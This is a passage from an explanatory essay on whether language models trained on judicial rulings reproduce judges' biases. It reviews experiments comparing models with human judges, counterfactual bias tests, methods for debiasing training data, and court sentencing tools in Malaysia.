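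Publication also filters the rulings. US appeals judges can leave routine opinions unpublished, so a collection of published ones probably contains too many unusual cases. Researchers may filter the cases further. Liu and colleagues retrieved 1,000 judgments and kept 657, partly because some described the evidence too vaguely. If careless judges write vague descriptions, excluding those judgments removes some of the rulings most likely to be wrong.

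Arguments that a judge ignores are harder to notice than missing cases. If a defendant has an alibi and the judge convicts without mentioning it, the judgment looks like a conviction of someone with no alibi. A researcher who compares defendants with similar recorded facts will also miss the problem, because the judge decided which facts to record.

### Filings and transcripts

Court filings would show what the parties argued before anyone knew the result. *ClassActionPrediction* (Semo, Bernsohn and colleagues, 2022) uses plaintiffs' complaints, rather than a court's summary, as inputs for US class actions, which are lawsuits brought on behalf of many people. A complaint has its own slant, so a fair input would also need the defendant's reply. That isn't always available. In 41% of the cases Liu and colleagues studied, the defendant had submitted no evidence.

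Transcripts would add the witnesses' own words and the judge's questions. Researchers could compare transcripts with judgments to see whose evidence the judge tended to leave out. But transcripts are much longer than a statement of facts, and a model that uses one has to assess which witnesses are credible. Liu and colleagues tried something similar by having models predict the judge's findings from the evidence before predicting the ruling. For general models, this closed 38.5% of the accuracy gap between predicting rulings from the evidence and predicting them from the judge's statement of facts.

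A model trained on the testimony itself, rather than the judge's account of it, would not necessarily be fairer. It couldn't rely on the judge's remark that a witness was unreliable, so it would have to predict which witnesses judges will disbelieve. If judges unfairly disbelieve members of a minority, the model may learn to discount their testimony too.

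## Whether large language models rule like human judges

Developers train general language models on millions of pages of judgments. If this training passed judges' biases on directly, an extra-legal factor that sways judges should also sway a model deciding the same case. Researchers have tested this by giving models the same cases that human judges had decided in earlier experiments, and the models often followed the law more closely than the judges did. But other tests, which change one fact about a defendant at a time, have found widespread bias in models.

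### A war crimes appeal

The legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn had 31 US federal judges decide an appeal adapted from the real war crimes case of Momčilo Perišić, the Yugoslav army's chief of staff. An international tribunal had convicted him of aiding crimes against Muslim civilians by supporting a Bosnian Serb army. The legal question was whether the support had to be "specifically directed" at the crimes. If so, general military aid was not enough for a conviction.

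Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. Half of the judges received a precedent holding that specific direction is necessary, which pointed toward overturning the conviction, and the other half received one holding that it isn't. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, a Serb who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. These differences between the defendants had no bearing on the legal question.

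The judges tended to discount the precedent, and they ruled for the sympathetic defendant more often than for the unsympathetic one. Law students who took part in the same experiment were more likely to follow the precedent and less influenced by sympathy.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the case to GPT-4o, which ruled much as the students had. The precedent strongly affected its decisions, but sympathy did not. They tried several ways of prompting it to act more like a human judge, but none worked. The published version of *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reports that many other models behaved similarly.

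GPT-4o's training data may have included the real Perišić case, but memorizing one case's outcome can't explain decisions that changed with the precedent. The evidence about the human judges is weaker. Only about eight of the 31 judges saw each of the four versions of the case, so the size of the sympathy effect is uncertain. The two defendants also differed in nationality, which may have influenced some judges. But nationality is also an extra-legal factor, so either way the judges seem to have had a bias that GPT-4o did not show.

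### A car accident and a choice of law

Klerman and Spamann (2024) gave 61 federal judges a problem more typical of a US judge's work than a war crimes appeal. A passenger was severely injured while her friend was driving, and the court valued her pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law has no cap. The judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied.

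Which state's law applied depended on where the court sat. A Wyoming court must apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A South Dakota court must apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which here meant the state where both friends lived. The accident always happened in one of these states and the friends lived in the other, so the two courts should reach opposite answers on the same facts. Klerman and Spamann also varied which friend was more sympathetic, for example by making one a paramedic and the other a drug dealer.

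The judges chose the legally correct state 52% of the time. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro both chose it 100% of the time. Only older models that don't reason step by step before answering did worse than the judges, and only slightly. In this experiment, sympathy swayed neither GPT-5 nor the judges.

The judges' score of 52% is close to chance, but it doesn't show that they were guessing. The experiment is balanced, so any judge who ignored where the court sits would score 50%, whether by always choosing Nebraska, always helping the more sympathetic party, or sincerely believing that the law of people's home state should govern their disputes. Posner and Saran also point out that South Dakota's test leaves room for discretion, so some of the decisions counted as errors there may have been lawful.

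The gap between 52% and 100% is weaker evidence against inheritance than it looks. A model that always gives the ruling judges are more likely to give can magnify a small majority, as in the invented bail court. If 52% of judges followed the law in each version of the case, such a model would follow it every time.

The war crimes result is harder to explain this way. GPT-4o changed its decision when the precedent changed. The judges in that experiment gave the precedent little weight, so a model that returned their most likely ruling would probably not have changed its decision.

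### Rules against justice

In some cases, following a clear rule produces a result that seems unfair. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) used short invented cases of this kind to compare GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and with legal professionals, including judges. Their six experiments included about 50,000 decisions.

The people balanced the rule against fairness. The models mostly applied whichever one they were told to, largely ignoring justice when told to follow the law and disregarding the rules when told to decide by justice. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents affected the people but had little effect on the models. The models' decisions also varied much less than the people's.

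Katz and Zamir found two kinds of prompt that made the models somewhat less rigid, though still far more rigid than people. One told the models to consider sympathy for the people in the case. The other asked them to predict what judges would decide instead of deciding for themselves. If a model departs from the rule more often when predicting judges' decisions than when acting as a judge, it has learned something about judges' departures from the rules that it doesn't apply in its own rulings. Part of the models' formalism may therefore come from how they respond to the task of judging, rather than from a failure to learn what judges do.

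The same rigidity appears outside court. Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law* describes experiments in which people sometimes gave up contractual rights, or shared a loss, when the other side faced real hardship. GPT-4o almost never agreed to share a loss, and it treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally right.

### Changing one fact at a time

Sympathy is only one extra-legal factor. Researchers study many of them through counterfactual testing, which changes a single fact in a case and leaves the rest alone. This gives a cleaner comparison than court records can. If a model gives a burglar 24 months when the file lists the defendant as "male" and 22 months when it lists "female", only the changed word or chance can explain the difference.

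Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, used this method on 16 language models. They started with 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and chose 65 factors that should not affect a sentence, such as the defendant's sex and wealth, the judge's age, and whether the court broadcast the trial online. These factors had 161 possible values in total, which gives 177,100 versions of the cases. Hu and colleagues left out combinations in which a factor could be legally relevant, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case. They gave the model each version in a separate query so that it could not compare versions.

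For each factor they then estimated an equation, which in simplified form is

ln(sentence + 1) = level for this case + effect of the changed fact + chance

The level for each case accounts for everything that stays the same across its versions, such as the seriousness of the crime. Because the equation uses the logarithm of the sentence length, the effect is roughly a percentage change. An effect of −0.05 for women (an invented figure) would mean the model gives a woman a sentence about 5% shorter than a man's in the same case.

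Changes in opposite directions cancel out in this estimate, so Hu and colleagues also measured inconsistency, the share of judgments in which changing a fact altered the sentence at all.

When the models' randomness was set to its minimum, changing a fact altered the result in more than 15% of judgments on average. Of the 15 models tested at this setting, 14 had more statistically significant effects than chance would produce. With 96 comparisons per model, about five would appear significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Demographic facts had effects more often than other facts. The defendant's wealth mattered in 10 of 13 models, while the victim's age mattered in only one.

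The models generally treated women more leniently when the defendant's sex made a difference, and they tended to give longer sentences to people registered as rural residents when household registration did. Rural registration is also associated with harsher sentences in Chinese courts. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models' biases tend to mirror those of real courts. The comparison is less direct for sex, because the research they cite on it is about jurors' decisions in a child abuse case rather than judges' sentences.

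Most comparisons used about a thousand cases, enough for a test to detect a small but steady difference, so a statistically significant effect isn't necessarily a large one. The models' overall errors were large. Their sentences differed from the real ones by an average of 65 months, and the average error was 219% of the real sentence. A sentence that is too short can't be off by more than 100%, so many of the models' sentences must have been far too long. The sentencing recommender of Dai and colleagues, which learned directly from rulings, usually came far closer. The general models had evidently not learned to imitate Chinese judges the way it had.

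One finding seems to support the idea that models inherit judges' biases. The models whose sentences were closer to the real ones had more biases, and Hu and colleagues suggest that a model that learns real judicial patterns also learns the biases in them. However, they measured bias here by counting significant effects, and that count also depends on how consistent a model's answers are. A 5% lean is easier to detect when the model's answers are otherwise consistent. Hu and colleagues found fewer biases in the more inconsistent models and suggest that randomness may hide them. The more accurate models may therefore be more biased or just more consistent. Comparing the sizes of the effects would be a better test than counting them.

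### Adam, Eve and two unnamed parents

A much smaller test from the Czech Republic suggests how large such effects can be. In *Gender Bias in LLMs*, Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) wrote a realistic divorce case and asked four models how the parents should divide their time with the children. The parents were called Adam and Eve in one version and Parent 1 and Parent 2 in the other. They then added one damaging fact about one parent, such as heavy drinking, and ran each combination 20 times.

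The table shows the average percentage of time that GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, gave to the parent with the damaging fact. Parent 1 has Adam's circumstances and Parent 2 has Eve's.

| Damaging fact | Adam | Eve | Parent 1 | Parent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy drinking | 28% | 32% | 19% | 28% |
| Repeated violence toward the other parent | 2% | 22% | 15% | 5% |
| Restricting the children's contacts | 40% | 47% | 43% | 44% |

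A violent Eve kept 20 percentage points more time than a violent Adam. Eve's circumstances don't explain this, because the parent in her position did worse when the labels were neutral. Eve also kept more time than Adam when the problem was depression, drug use, debt, excessive gaming or violence toward the children, though usually by less than 6 points.

The 20-point gap is uncertain. The model's answers for a violent Eve varied widely, with a standard deviation of 34 points, so a handful of unusual answers could have produced much of the difference. Harašta and colleagues call their results preliminary and don't claim to have established a cause. They also note that the neutral version hints at each parent's sex, since Parent 2 took parental leave and earns less.

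### When the better advocate wins

In a real dispute, a judge also hears from lawyers on each side. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested how much a model's ruling depends on who argues the case. The study used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in each, so competent lawyers could reasonably disagree about the answer. Four models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 model set-ups acted as judges, some of them the same model with more or less reasoning.

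Because the researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, each should have won half the time if only the merits mattered. On average, the stronger advocate in each pairing won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. In the most uneven pairing, the stronger advocate's win rate ranged from 63% with the least affected judge to over 90% with the most affected.

A judge ought to respond to a better legal argument, so not all of this is bias. A low figure isn't always good either, as Suttle and Lillis acknowledge, because a model that picked winners at random would look impossible to persuade. They didn't test human judges the same way, so we can't tell whether the models are unusually easy to sway. But the study does show that when lawyers disagree about the answer, we should not expect the perfect consistency GPT-5 showed in the choice-of-law case.

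### How a model can be both formalist and biased

Models can disregard sympathy in one experiment and give women shorter sentences in another because the two experiments involve different kinds of decision. In the choice-of-law case, the law determines the answer and the model has only two options, so a slight bias toward one party won't change the result. A prison term is a number within a range, so a slight bias changes it directly. A model can therefore follow the law faithfully where the law settles the question and still be biased where the law leaves room for choice. Sentencing and custody decisions both involve a lot of discretion.

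The same distinction may explain the conflicting evidence about consistency, since a model may give consistent answers when a rule is clear but not when the arguments are close. Katz and Zamir found much less variation among models than among people. But Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, whose work Posner and Saran describe, tested models repeatedly on the same legal disputes, and some gave inconsistent answers on up to half of them.

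The choice of models could matter too. Hu and colleagues mostly used small and medium-sized models that do not reason before answering, while the perfect scores in the choice-of-law case came from GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Better reasoning might also reduce bias in sentencing, but there is little evidence of that so far. The one reasoning model Hu and colleagues tested, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was not significantly fairer than the others, and newer models were not clearly less biased than older ones.

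The newest models in these experiments, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from late 2025. The much stronger models of late 2026 may behave differently. A perfect score on a choice-of-law problem is also a poor predictor of how they would sentence defendants.

### Tracing a bias to its source

Even a clear bias in a model could have come from at least three places: the rulings in its training data, the other text in that data, or the later training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant. In this later training, people or other models typically rate answers, and the model learns to produce answers that score well. Developers often use this stage to discourage prejudice and illegal advice.

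The Czech result could have come from more than one of these sources. Czech courts gave mothers sole custody in 64.5% of cases in 2024, so a model trained on their rulings might favor Eve. Novels, news reports and online discussions often portray men as the violent partner, so a model trained only on those might favor her too. Later training could also have affected how the model responds to any mention of domestic violence.

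Some of the biases that Hu and colleagues found probably did not come directly from rulings. For example, Chinese judgments rarely mention a defendant's sexual orientation, yet changing it affected the sentences some models gave. Their findings on rural residents more strongly suggest that the models inherited bias from rulings, because Chinese judgments record household registration and the models are biased in the same direction as the courts. But prejudice against rural migrants also exists outside the courts, so it presumably appears in other Chinese text too.

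The source of the models' formalism is just as unclear. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have ignored sympathy because its developer built in safeguards that favor following the law, or because it learned to decide cases the way judges say they do. Posner developed the second explanation in an April 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* In his account, models learn from the "official story" of law, the formal reasons given in published opinions, and have no access to the motives behind them. A judge who reverses a conviction out of sympathy will normally cite a precedent and not mention the sympathy.

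If Posner is right, training on judgments could itself make a model more formalist than the judges who wrote them. A model could still learn about sympathy from the fact that likable defendants win more often than the stated reasons would predict, but it would have to learn this from many cases in which the judge also chose which facts to report. The link between a defendant's sex and the length of the sentence is much easier to learn, since both are usually in the text. This could be why models show a bias by sex but not by sympathy, though nobody has tested it.

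Some evidence suggests that later training matters. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner describes an experiment, run with Matthew Krzus, in which five models advised on whether to break a contract for a better deal when the other side would be fully compensated. GPT-5 recommended breaking it 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time, although every model correctly calculated when a breach would be profitable. Models from different developers probably learn from many of the same legal texts, so Rizner suggests that differing safeguards may explain the gap. But differences in the developers' other training data could also explain it, and the developers don't publish enough about that data to rule this out.

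In The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026), Daniel Ho of Stanford discusses a judge who had asked chatbots what words mean. Ho calls it a mistake to treat a chatbot as "a lookup engine for American English", because this overlooks how developers train and tune it. Treating a chatbot's ruling as a summary of past rulings would be a similar mistake.

### An experiment that could separate the sources

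All of these studies tested finished models, so their results reflect the combined effect of everything in the training. To separate the effects of different parts of the training, researchers would have to train several versions of one model, varying those parts. They could train one version on a large body of text that includes judgments and another on the same text without them, then give both the same later training and run the same counterfactual tests before and after it.

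Suppose that the tests show how many months longer a model's sentences are for men than for women in otherwise identical cases. The results might look like this (all figures invented):

| | Before later training | After later training |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without judgments | 2 months | 1 month |
| Trained with judgments | 5 months | 2 months |

In this example, other text alone produces a bias of 2 months, and adding judgments raises it to 5. Later training then reduces it to 2. Someone who tested only the finished model trained with judgments might conclude that judgments had contributed little.

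The comparison is feasible because some collections of training text, including the one Kandpal and colleagues assembled, keep court decisions in separate parts that researchers can leave out. Researchers would also have to remove news stories and textbooks that describe rulings, or the judges would still have some influence on the model trained without their decisions.

Researchers could test even more clearly whether rulings can transmit a bias by planting an artificial one. They could add 10% to the sentences of all defendants born in odd-numbered months and train a model on the altered judgments. No other text contains a prejudice against people born in March, so if the model gave them longer sentences, it must have learned this from the rulings. Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment, but they changed every defendant's sentence and did not use a general language model, which would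 also have been trained on other text. Researchers would need both experiments, because a planted bias would not show where an existing model's bias against men came from.

Training large models several times is expensive, and results from small models may not apply to large ones. A cheaper first step would be to study open-weight models, whose developers often release both the finished model and the version from before the later training. The earlier version may not follow instructions reliably, but researchers could give it an unfinished judgment and compare the probabilities it assigns to different prison terms. Running the same cases through both versions would show how much bias the later training had added or removed, but not how much came from the rulings rather than the other training text.

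## Averaging judges and removing bias from the data

When rulings pass judges' biases on to a model, developers can train it on rulings from so many judges that individual biases cancel out, or try to remove the bias from the data or the predictions.

The case for averaging is strongest where judges' biases differ. A defendant is assigned one judge by chance and is subject to that judge's severity, sympathies and mood. A model trained on hundreds of judges predicts roughly what they would do on average. Opposite prejudices cancel out in that average, so the model could treat defendants more equally than any one judge does. Averaging can shrink the severity, response and chance terms in the earlier five-term sum for a sentence.

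### Models that outperform the experts they copy

A statistical copy of an expert can be more accurate than the expert. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) used ratings from 29 clinical psychologists, who each judged how likely 861 psychiatric patients were to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based on 11 scores from a personality test. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula that predicted the psychologist's ratings from a weighted sum of the 11 scores. He did not use the patients' actual diagnoses to fit it.

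The table shows how well each set of ratings matched the diagnoses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Source of the ratings | Correlation with diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Formula copying a typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Formula copying that average | 0.33 |
| Formula with the best weights for predicting diagnoses | 0.46 |

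Goldberg's explanation is that people are inconsistent. Boredom, fatigue and distraction lead them to rate the same profile differently on different days, whereas a formula always applies the same weights. In simplified form,

formula's accuracy = *G* × *E*

psychologist's accuracy = *G* × *E* × *S* + extra

*G* is how closely the copied formula agrees with the best formula (0.68 on average), and *E* is how well the best formula predicts diagnoses (0.46). Multiplying them gives 0.31. Multiplying by *S*, which is how closely the copied formula reproduces the psychologist's own ratings (0.77 on average), lowers this to 0.24. The extra, which is whatever psychologists gain from patterns that a weighted sum misses, added back only about 0.04.

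Averaging the psychologists' judgments worked better than copying one psychologist. Copying the average added nothing, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. But the average still fell well short of 0.46, because the psychologists as a group gave some scores too much weight and others too little, and averaging can't correct an error that most of them share.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) reviewed later studies and found one published exception, in which bank loan officers predicted bankruptcies slightly better than formulas copying them (74% against 72%). A reanalysis with rescaled financial data reversed that result.

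Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reported that even formulas with random weights beat real judges, provided that each input counted in the right direction. Much of the gain from formulas modeled on experts may therefore come from consistency alone, not from the experts' wisdom. A consistent formula can still be unfair. If an expert gives weight to a patient's race, a formula that has race as an input will do the same for every patient.

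### Predicting missed court dates in New York

The best evidence from courts comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), which used records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Under state law, bail judges were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would fail to return to court, so the researchers trained a model to predict that from the current charge, criminal record and age, but not race or ethnicity.

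Judges freed almost half of the defendants the model ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those freed missed a court date. However, judges may have known something about the defendants they jailed that the records didn't show, and nobody can observe what those defendants would have done if released.

Kleinberg and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with the most lenient fifth of judges, who released 83% of defendants. The next most lenient fifth had a jailing rate 6.6 percentage points higher. Because the court assigned cases almost at random, the two groups of judges had similar defendants. The researchers could therefore use a model to select more defendants to jail from those the lenient judges had released, stop when the jailing rate matched the stricter judges' rate, and compare the results. This required data only on people who had been released.

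They tested two models this way. One predicted defendants' behavior. The other predicted only judges' decisions and jailed the defendants judges were most likely to jail.

| Who chooses the extra defendants to jail | Fall in missed court dates from jailing 6.6 points more | Extra jailing needed for a 9.9% fall |
|---|---|---|
| The stricter judges | 9.9% | 6.6 points |
| Model of judges' decisions | 13.4% | 4.7 points |
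| Model of defendants' behavior | 20.1% | 2.8 points |

The model of judges' decisions beat the judges, as Goldberg's formulas had beaten the psychologists. Models of individual judges did too, so the gain didn't come only from pooling many people's opinions. The judges could see a defendant's demeanor and clothing, which the models could not, but on average this seems to have made their decisions worse. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that judges respond to noise as if it were information.

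This is good evidence that a model trained to imitate judges can outperform them, but not that imitation removes bias. The comparison counts missed court dates, and a model could reduce those while still treating one group more harshly than another at the same risk.

The researchers also simulated letting the model of defendants' behavior make every bail decision. It could cut missed court dates by 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail 42% fewer people without more missed dates. To get these figures, they had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Under the worst assumption they tested, 58% of the reduction in missed dates and 44% of the reduction in jailing remained. Black and Hispanic defendants made up 90.1% of those the model would jail, compared with 88.9% under the judges. When the researchers constrained the model to lower that share, it still produced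 fewer missed dates than the judges did.

Judges may not all be equally at fault. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* describes a later analysis of New York bail decisions by Ashesh Rambachan, who estimates that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes about risk. Some of the other 80% may make them too. Rambachan also stresses that replacing judges would not necessarily be better, because that depends on the justice system's goals.

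### What averaging leaves behind

Suppose that judges' sentences for the same minority defendant have a standard deviation of 6 months, and that judges on average add 3 months because the defendant belongs to the minority (invented figures). Averaging the sentences of *n* independent judges divides the standard deviation by √*n* but does not change the 3-month bias. The typical error below combines this bias with the remaining noise, using Kahneman's rule that average squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared.

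| Judges averaged | Remaining noise | Shared bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 3 months | 6.7 months |
| 4 | 3 months | 3 months | 4.2 months |
| 100 | 0.6 months | 3 months | 3.1 months |
| 10,000 | 0.06 months | 3 months | 3.0 months |

The shared bias accounts for 20% of the average squared error with one judge and 96% with 100 judges. The larger court is much more accurate, and nearly all of its remaining error falls on one group. Karnow (2022), a retired judge, makes the same distinction without numbers in *Machine intelligence in court*. Karnow thinks AI could in theory limit the idiosyncratic biases of individual judges but may not avoid systemic bias.

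The noise falls to 0.6 months only if judges' errors are independent, but judges in the same courthouse often pick up the same habits. If half of the variance between judges came from their courts, averaging 100 judges from four courts would leave about 2.2 months of noise.

The average also depends on who sits on the bench and who hears the most cases. In the invented court described earlier, Judge A gives minority defendants 5 months more than others and Judge B gives them 1 month more. If they hear equal numbers of cases, a model learns a gap of 3 months. If Judge A hears 80% of the cases, it learns a gap of 4.2 months. Cohen and Yang's main estimate is that the racial sentencing gap is 3.0 months larger for Republican-appointed judges, so raising their share of the bench from half to three quarters would widen the average gap by about 0.75 months, without any change in the law.

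Averaging also treats a judge who is right before everyone else as an outlier. Chen (2018) points out in *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* that a single landmark case can overturn decades of decisions. A model trained on those decades would mostly have learned the rejected rule.

### Deleting race or sex

The simplest way to remove a shared bias is to delete the characteristic that triggers it, as the developers of a Malaysian sentencing tool did with race. This works if nothing else in the data reveals the characteristic.

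Something else in the data usually correlates with ethnicity. Suppose that every case merits 24 months, that judges add 3 months for minority defendants, and that two districts have equal numbers of cases. Minority defendants make up 80% of cases in the north and 20% in the south. A model trained with the district but not ethnicity learns to predict 26.4 months in the north and 24.6 in the south. On average, minority defendants still get about 1.1 months more than others. Majority defendants in the north now get 2.4 extra months too, because most defendants in their district belong to the group the judges were biased against.

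A statistically better method is to keep ethnicity in the data during training and then make every prediction as if the defendant belonged to the majority. The model can attribute the 3 months to ethnicity instead of to the district, so everyone gets 24 months. But this assumes that the recorded facts capture every legitimate difference between the groups' cases. It also requires the court to collect and use data on ethnicity, which many people would find harder to accept than deleting it.

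### Subtracting judge effects

Chen argues that a model that predicts rulings very accurately must have learned the extra-legal influences on them, so developers need to remove those influences before anyone uses the predictions. Where courts assign cases at random, researchers can estimate how each judge affects rulings and subtract that effect. Chen doesn't give a procedure for this, but the invented court shows how a simple one would work.

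Subtracting each judge's severity (4 months above average for Judge A, 4 below for Judge B) and response (1 month either way) gives:

| | Original sentence | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A, minority defendant | 32 | 27 |
| Judge A, majority defendant | 27 | 24 |
| Judge B, minority defendant | 22 | 27 |
| Judge B, majority defendant | 21 | 24 |

It no longer matters which judge a defendant gets, but the 3-month gap between the groups is untouched.

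Comparing judges still can't show how much of that gap is bias. The four original sentences would be the same if the judges shared no bias and the minority defendants' cases merited 27 months. Adding judges and cases would only make the estimates of the differences between judges more precise.

Researchers can measure some influences that judges share by other means. According to Chen, US immigration judges were 3.7 percentage points more likely to grant asylum the day after a win in professional football than after a loss, and the effect almost disappeared if the applicant had a lawyer. This pattern would be detectable even if every judge reacted the same way, because football results are unrelated to the strength of asylum claims. A developer could include the football result as an input in training and then set it to the same value for every prediction. Chen describes many such influences,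 including sentences 8% longer when the judge and defendant share a first initial, but researchers who test many possibilities will find some by chance. The method also does not carry over to race, because race is not randomly assigned across cases as football results effectively are.

Subtraction also takes a lot of data. If sentences have a standard deviation of about 20 months and a judge has sentenced 50 people from each group, the estimate of the judge's gap between the groups has a standard error of about 4 months. For many judges, the correction would be mostly noise.

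### Predicting for a reference judge

Developers could choose one judge as a standard instead of averaging them all. They would include each judge's identity in the training data, then have the model predict what the chosen judge would do in each new case. Choosing Judge B would cut the invented court's gap from 3 months to 1.

It would also import Judge B's other tendencies, including sentences 2 or 3 months shorter than the cases merit. Developers could correct for the leniency only if they knew the right level of severity. The judge must also have heard enough cases of every kind, which would rule out most judges for rare crimes. A small gap doesn't prove that a judge is fair, because unrecorded differences between cases can hide a bias.

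### Training on outcomes

When the law asks judges to predict something, developers can use what actually happened as the training label instead of the judge's ruling. This produced the larger gain in New York, but it doesn't guarantee equal treatment.

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) tested a New York bail model trained on pretrial misconduct instead of judges' rulings, without data on race or ethnicity. When set to release 73% of defendants, the city's average, the model recommended releasing white defendants at a rate 8 percentage points higher than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The same researchers estimated a smaller gap, 4.2 points, for New York's judges.

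One likely reason is that the model relies on imperfect signs of risk. If Black defendants have longer arrest records, perhaps because police stop them more often, those who would have behaved well look riskier than similar white defendants. The result is compatible with bias reversal, because bias reversal implies only that more biased judges would have made the model more favorable to Black defendants, which could still leave the groups treated unequally.

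Inconsistent judges can help with another difficulty, selective labels. A judge who usually detains a certain kind of defendant but occasionally releases one on a whim creates a record of how such defendants behave after release. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* analyzes learning from noisy decisions in hiring and concludes that such learning could remove bias completely only under extreme conditions, though reducing bias is more plausible.

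The outcome may also depend on human decisions. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* describes models trained on new convictions instead of arrests, so that a wrongful arrest doesn't count as reoffending. But this leaves out crimes that don't lead to a conviction. Courts also decide convictions, so any bias in their findings of guilt can re-enter the data through the label.

Most rulings have no outcome that a model could be trained on. Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail because the legal question is narrow. They warn against extending their conclusion to sentencing, where deterrence, retribution and remorse also matter.

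### Asking people for new labels

Developers could also ignore the old rulings and pay people to decide the cases again. The wording of the question they are asked then matters. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues tested this in *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), using invented rules about office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each rule banned anything with at least one of three features, such as a high sugar content in meals.

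For each rule, one group of online workers answered only factual questions about whether the features were present. Another group saw the rule and decided whether an item broke it. Since the features alone determined whether an item broke the rule, the two methods should have given the same answers. But the factual answers implied more violations for all four rules, by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs and less than 8 for clothing and comments. Explaining the purpose of the factual questions did not remove the difference. Models trained on the factual answers also found too many violations.

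To avoid judges' bias, a developer might ask annotators only for facts, such as whether a defendant threatened someone, and let software apply the law. The experiment suggests that this could make a system harsher than people who judge the violation directly. Court rulings don't have this problem, because judges already decide whether someone broke a rule.

Balagopalan and colleagues did not use court cases or legal experts, so the size of the effect in law is unknown. New labels help only if the new labelers don't share the judges' bias. A panel drawn from the same society may well share it, and if the panel reads facts written by the original judge, its labels will reflect that judge's selection of evidence.

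### Deciding which differences are bias

Each of these remedies removes some differences between rulings and keeps others, and we can't determine from the data which to remove. Suppose judges give employed defendants shorter sentences and minority defendants are less often employed. Keeping employment in the model preserves part of the gap between the groups, but deleting it discards a factor that the law may allow judges to consider.

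Chen proposes a principle for such choices: people should answer only for what they can control. That excludes race, but it would also exclude youth, which many legal systems treat as a reason for leniency. The law would have to settle the question, and where it doesn't, the developer's answer becomes part of the system. Subtracting a judge's severity from the data is also such a choice. If one judge gives short sentences because she doubts that prison deters crime, replacing her view with the average removes a lawful disagreement from the data.

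### France's ban on profiling judges

Estimating judge effects requires knowing which rulings came from the same judge. A French law of March 2019 prohibits reusing the identity data of judges and court clerks with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analyzing, comparing or predicting their professional practices.

France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban, accepting that profiling could expose judges to pressure and encourage litigants to shop for a favorable court, which could harm the justice system. Profiles may also be misleading because French panels deliberate in secret and issue one judgment, so a count of rulings under one judge's name may reflect colleagues' votes. And as the asylum research showed, judges with different grant rates may have had different cases. A judge who expects to appear in a public ranking might also move toward the average to avoid attention.

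Researchers can still compare how the courts as a whole treat different groups of litigants, but the ban makes it risky to test whether some judges treat those groups more unequally than others, or whether a judge's background matters. It also obstructs the method Arnold and colleagues used to estimate shared bias in bail decisions, because that method relies on differences between judges' release rates.

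Researchers can do such work without publishing judges' names, or even using them. Kleinberg and colleagues used anonymous judge identifiers. If French courts provided similar codes, researchers could measure differences between judges without exposing anyone to a public ranking. Outsiders who have only published judgments would still need the names to tell which rulings came from the same judge, so independent audits would depend on the courts' cooperation.

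## Courts and arbitrators that use systems trained on past decisions

Courts in Malaysia, Taiwan and China, and a large arbitration organization in the United States, have trained systems on past decisions. Officially, a person makes the final decision in every case. The developers took different steps against bias, and outsiders can check very little of what they did.

### Sentencing in Sabah and Sarawak

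The Malaysian judiciary developed a sentencing tool with Sarawak Information Systems, a state government company. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Malaysia* (2026), a court in Kota Kinabalu, Sabah, first used it in February 2020, in drug cases. The tool recommends a sentence, and the judge decides whether to follow it.

Reuters' *As courts test AI sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (2022) reports that the company trained the tool on cases from 2014 to 2019 and removed race from the data. The chief judge of the two states told Liew, in *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing*, that the inputs were employment, age, marital status, nationality, gender and past acquittals. Some of these may correlate with race, so deleting race may not have removed its influence. Gender remains in the data, so the model can learn any tendency judges have to sentence men and women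 differently. Past acquittals are a strange input because the tool could recommend longer sentences for people on the grounds that courts had previously acquitted them.

The Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian policy think tank, reviewed the tool in 2020. It thought that removing race was valuable but not enough to make the system perfect, and that five years of data was somewhat limited compared with the databases used in other countries. However, more data would not remove a bias that the judges shared.

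The institute also found that judges followed the recommendation in a third of the cases it analyzed, all of which involved rape or drug possession. Some judges gave shorter sentences because of mitigating factors. Others gave longer ones because they thought the recommended sentence would not deter people enough.

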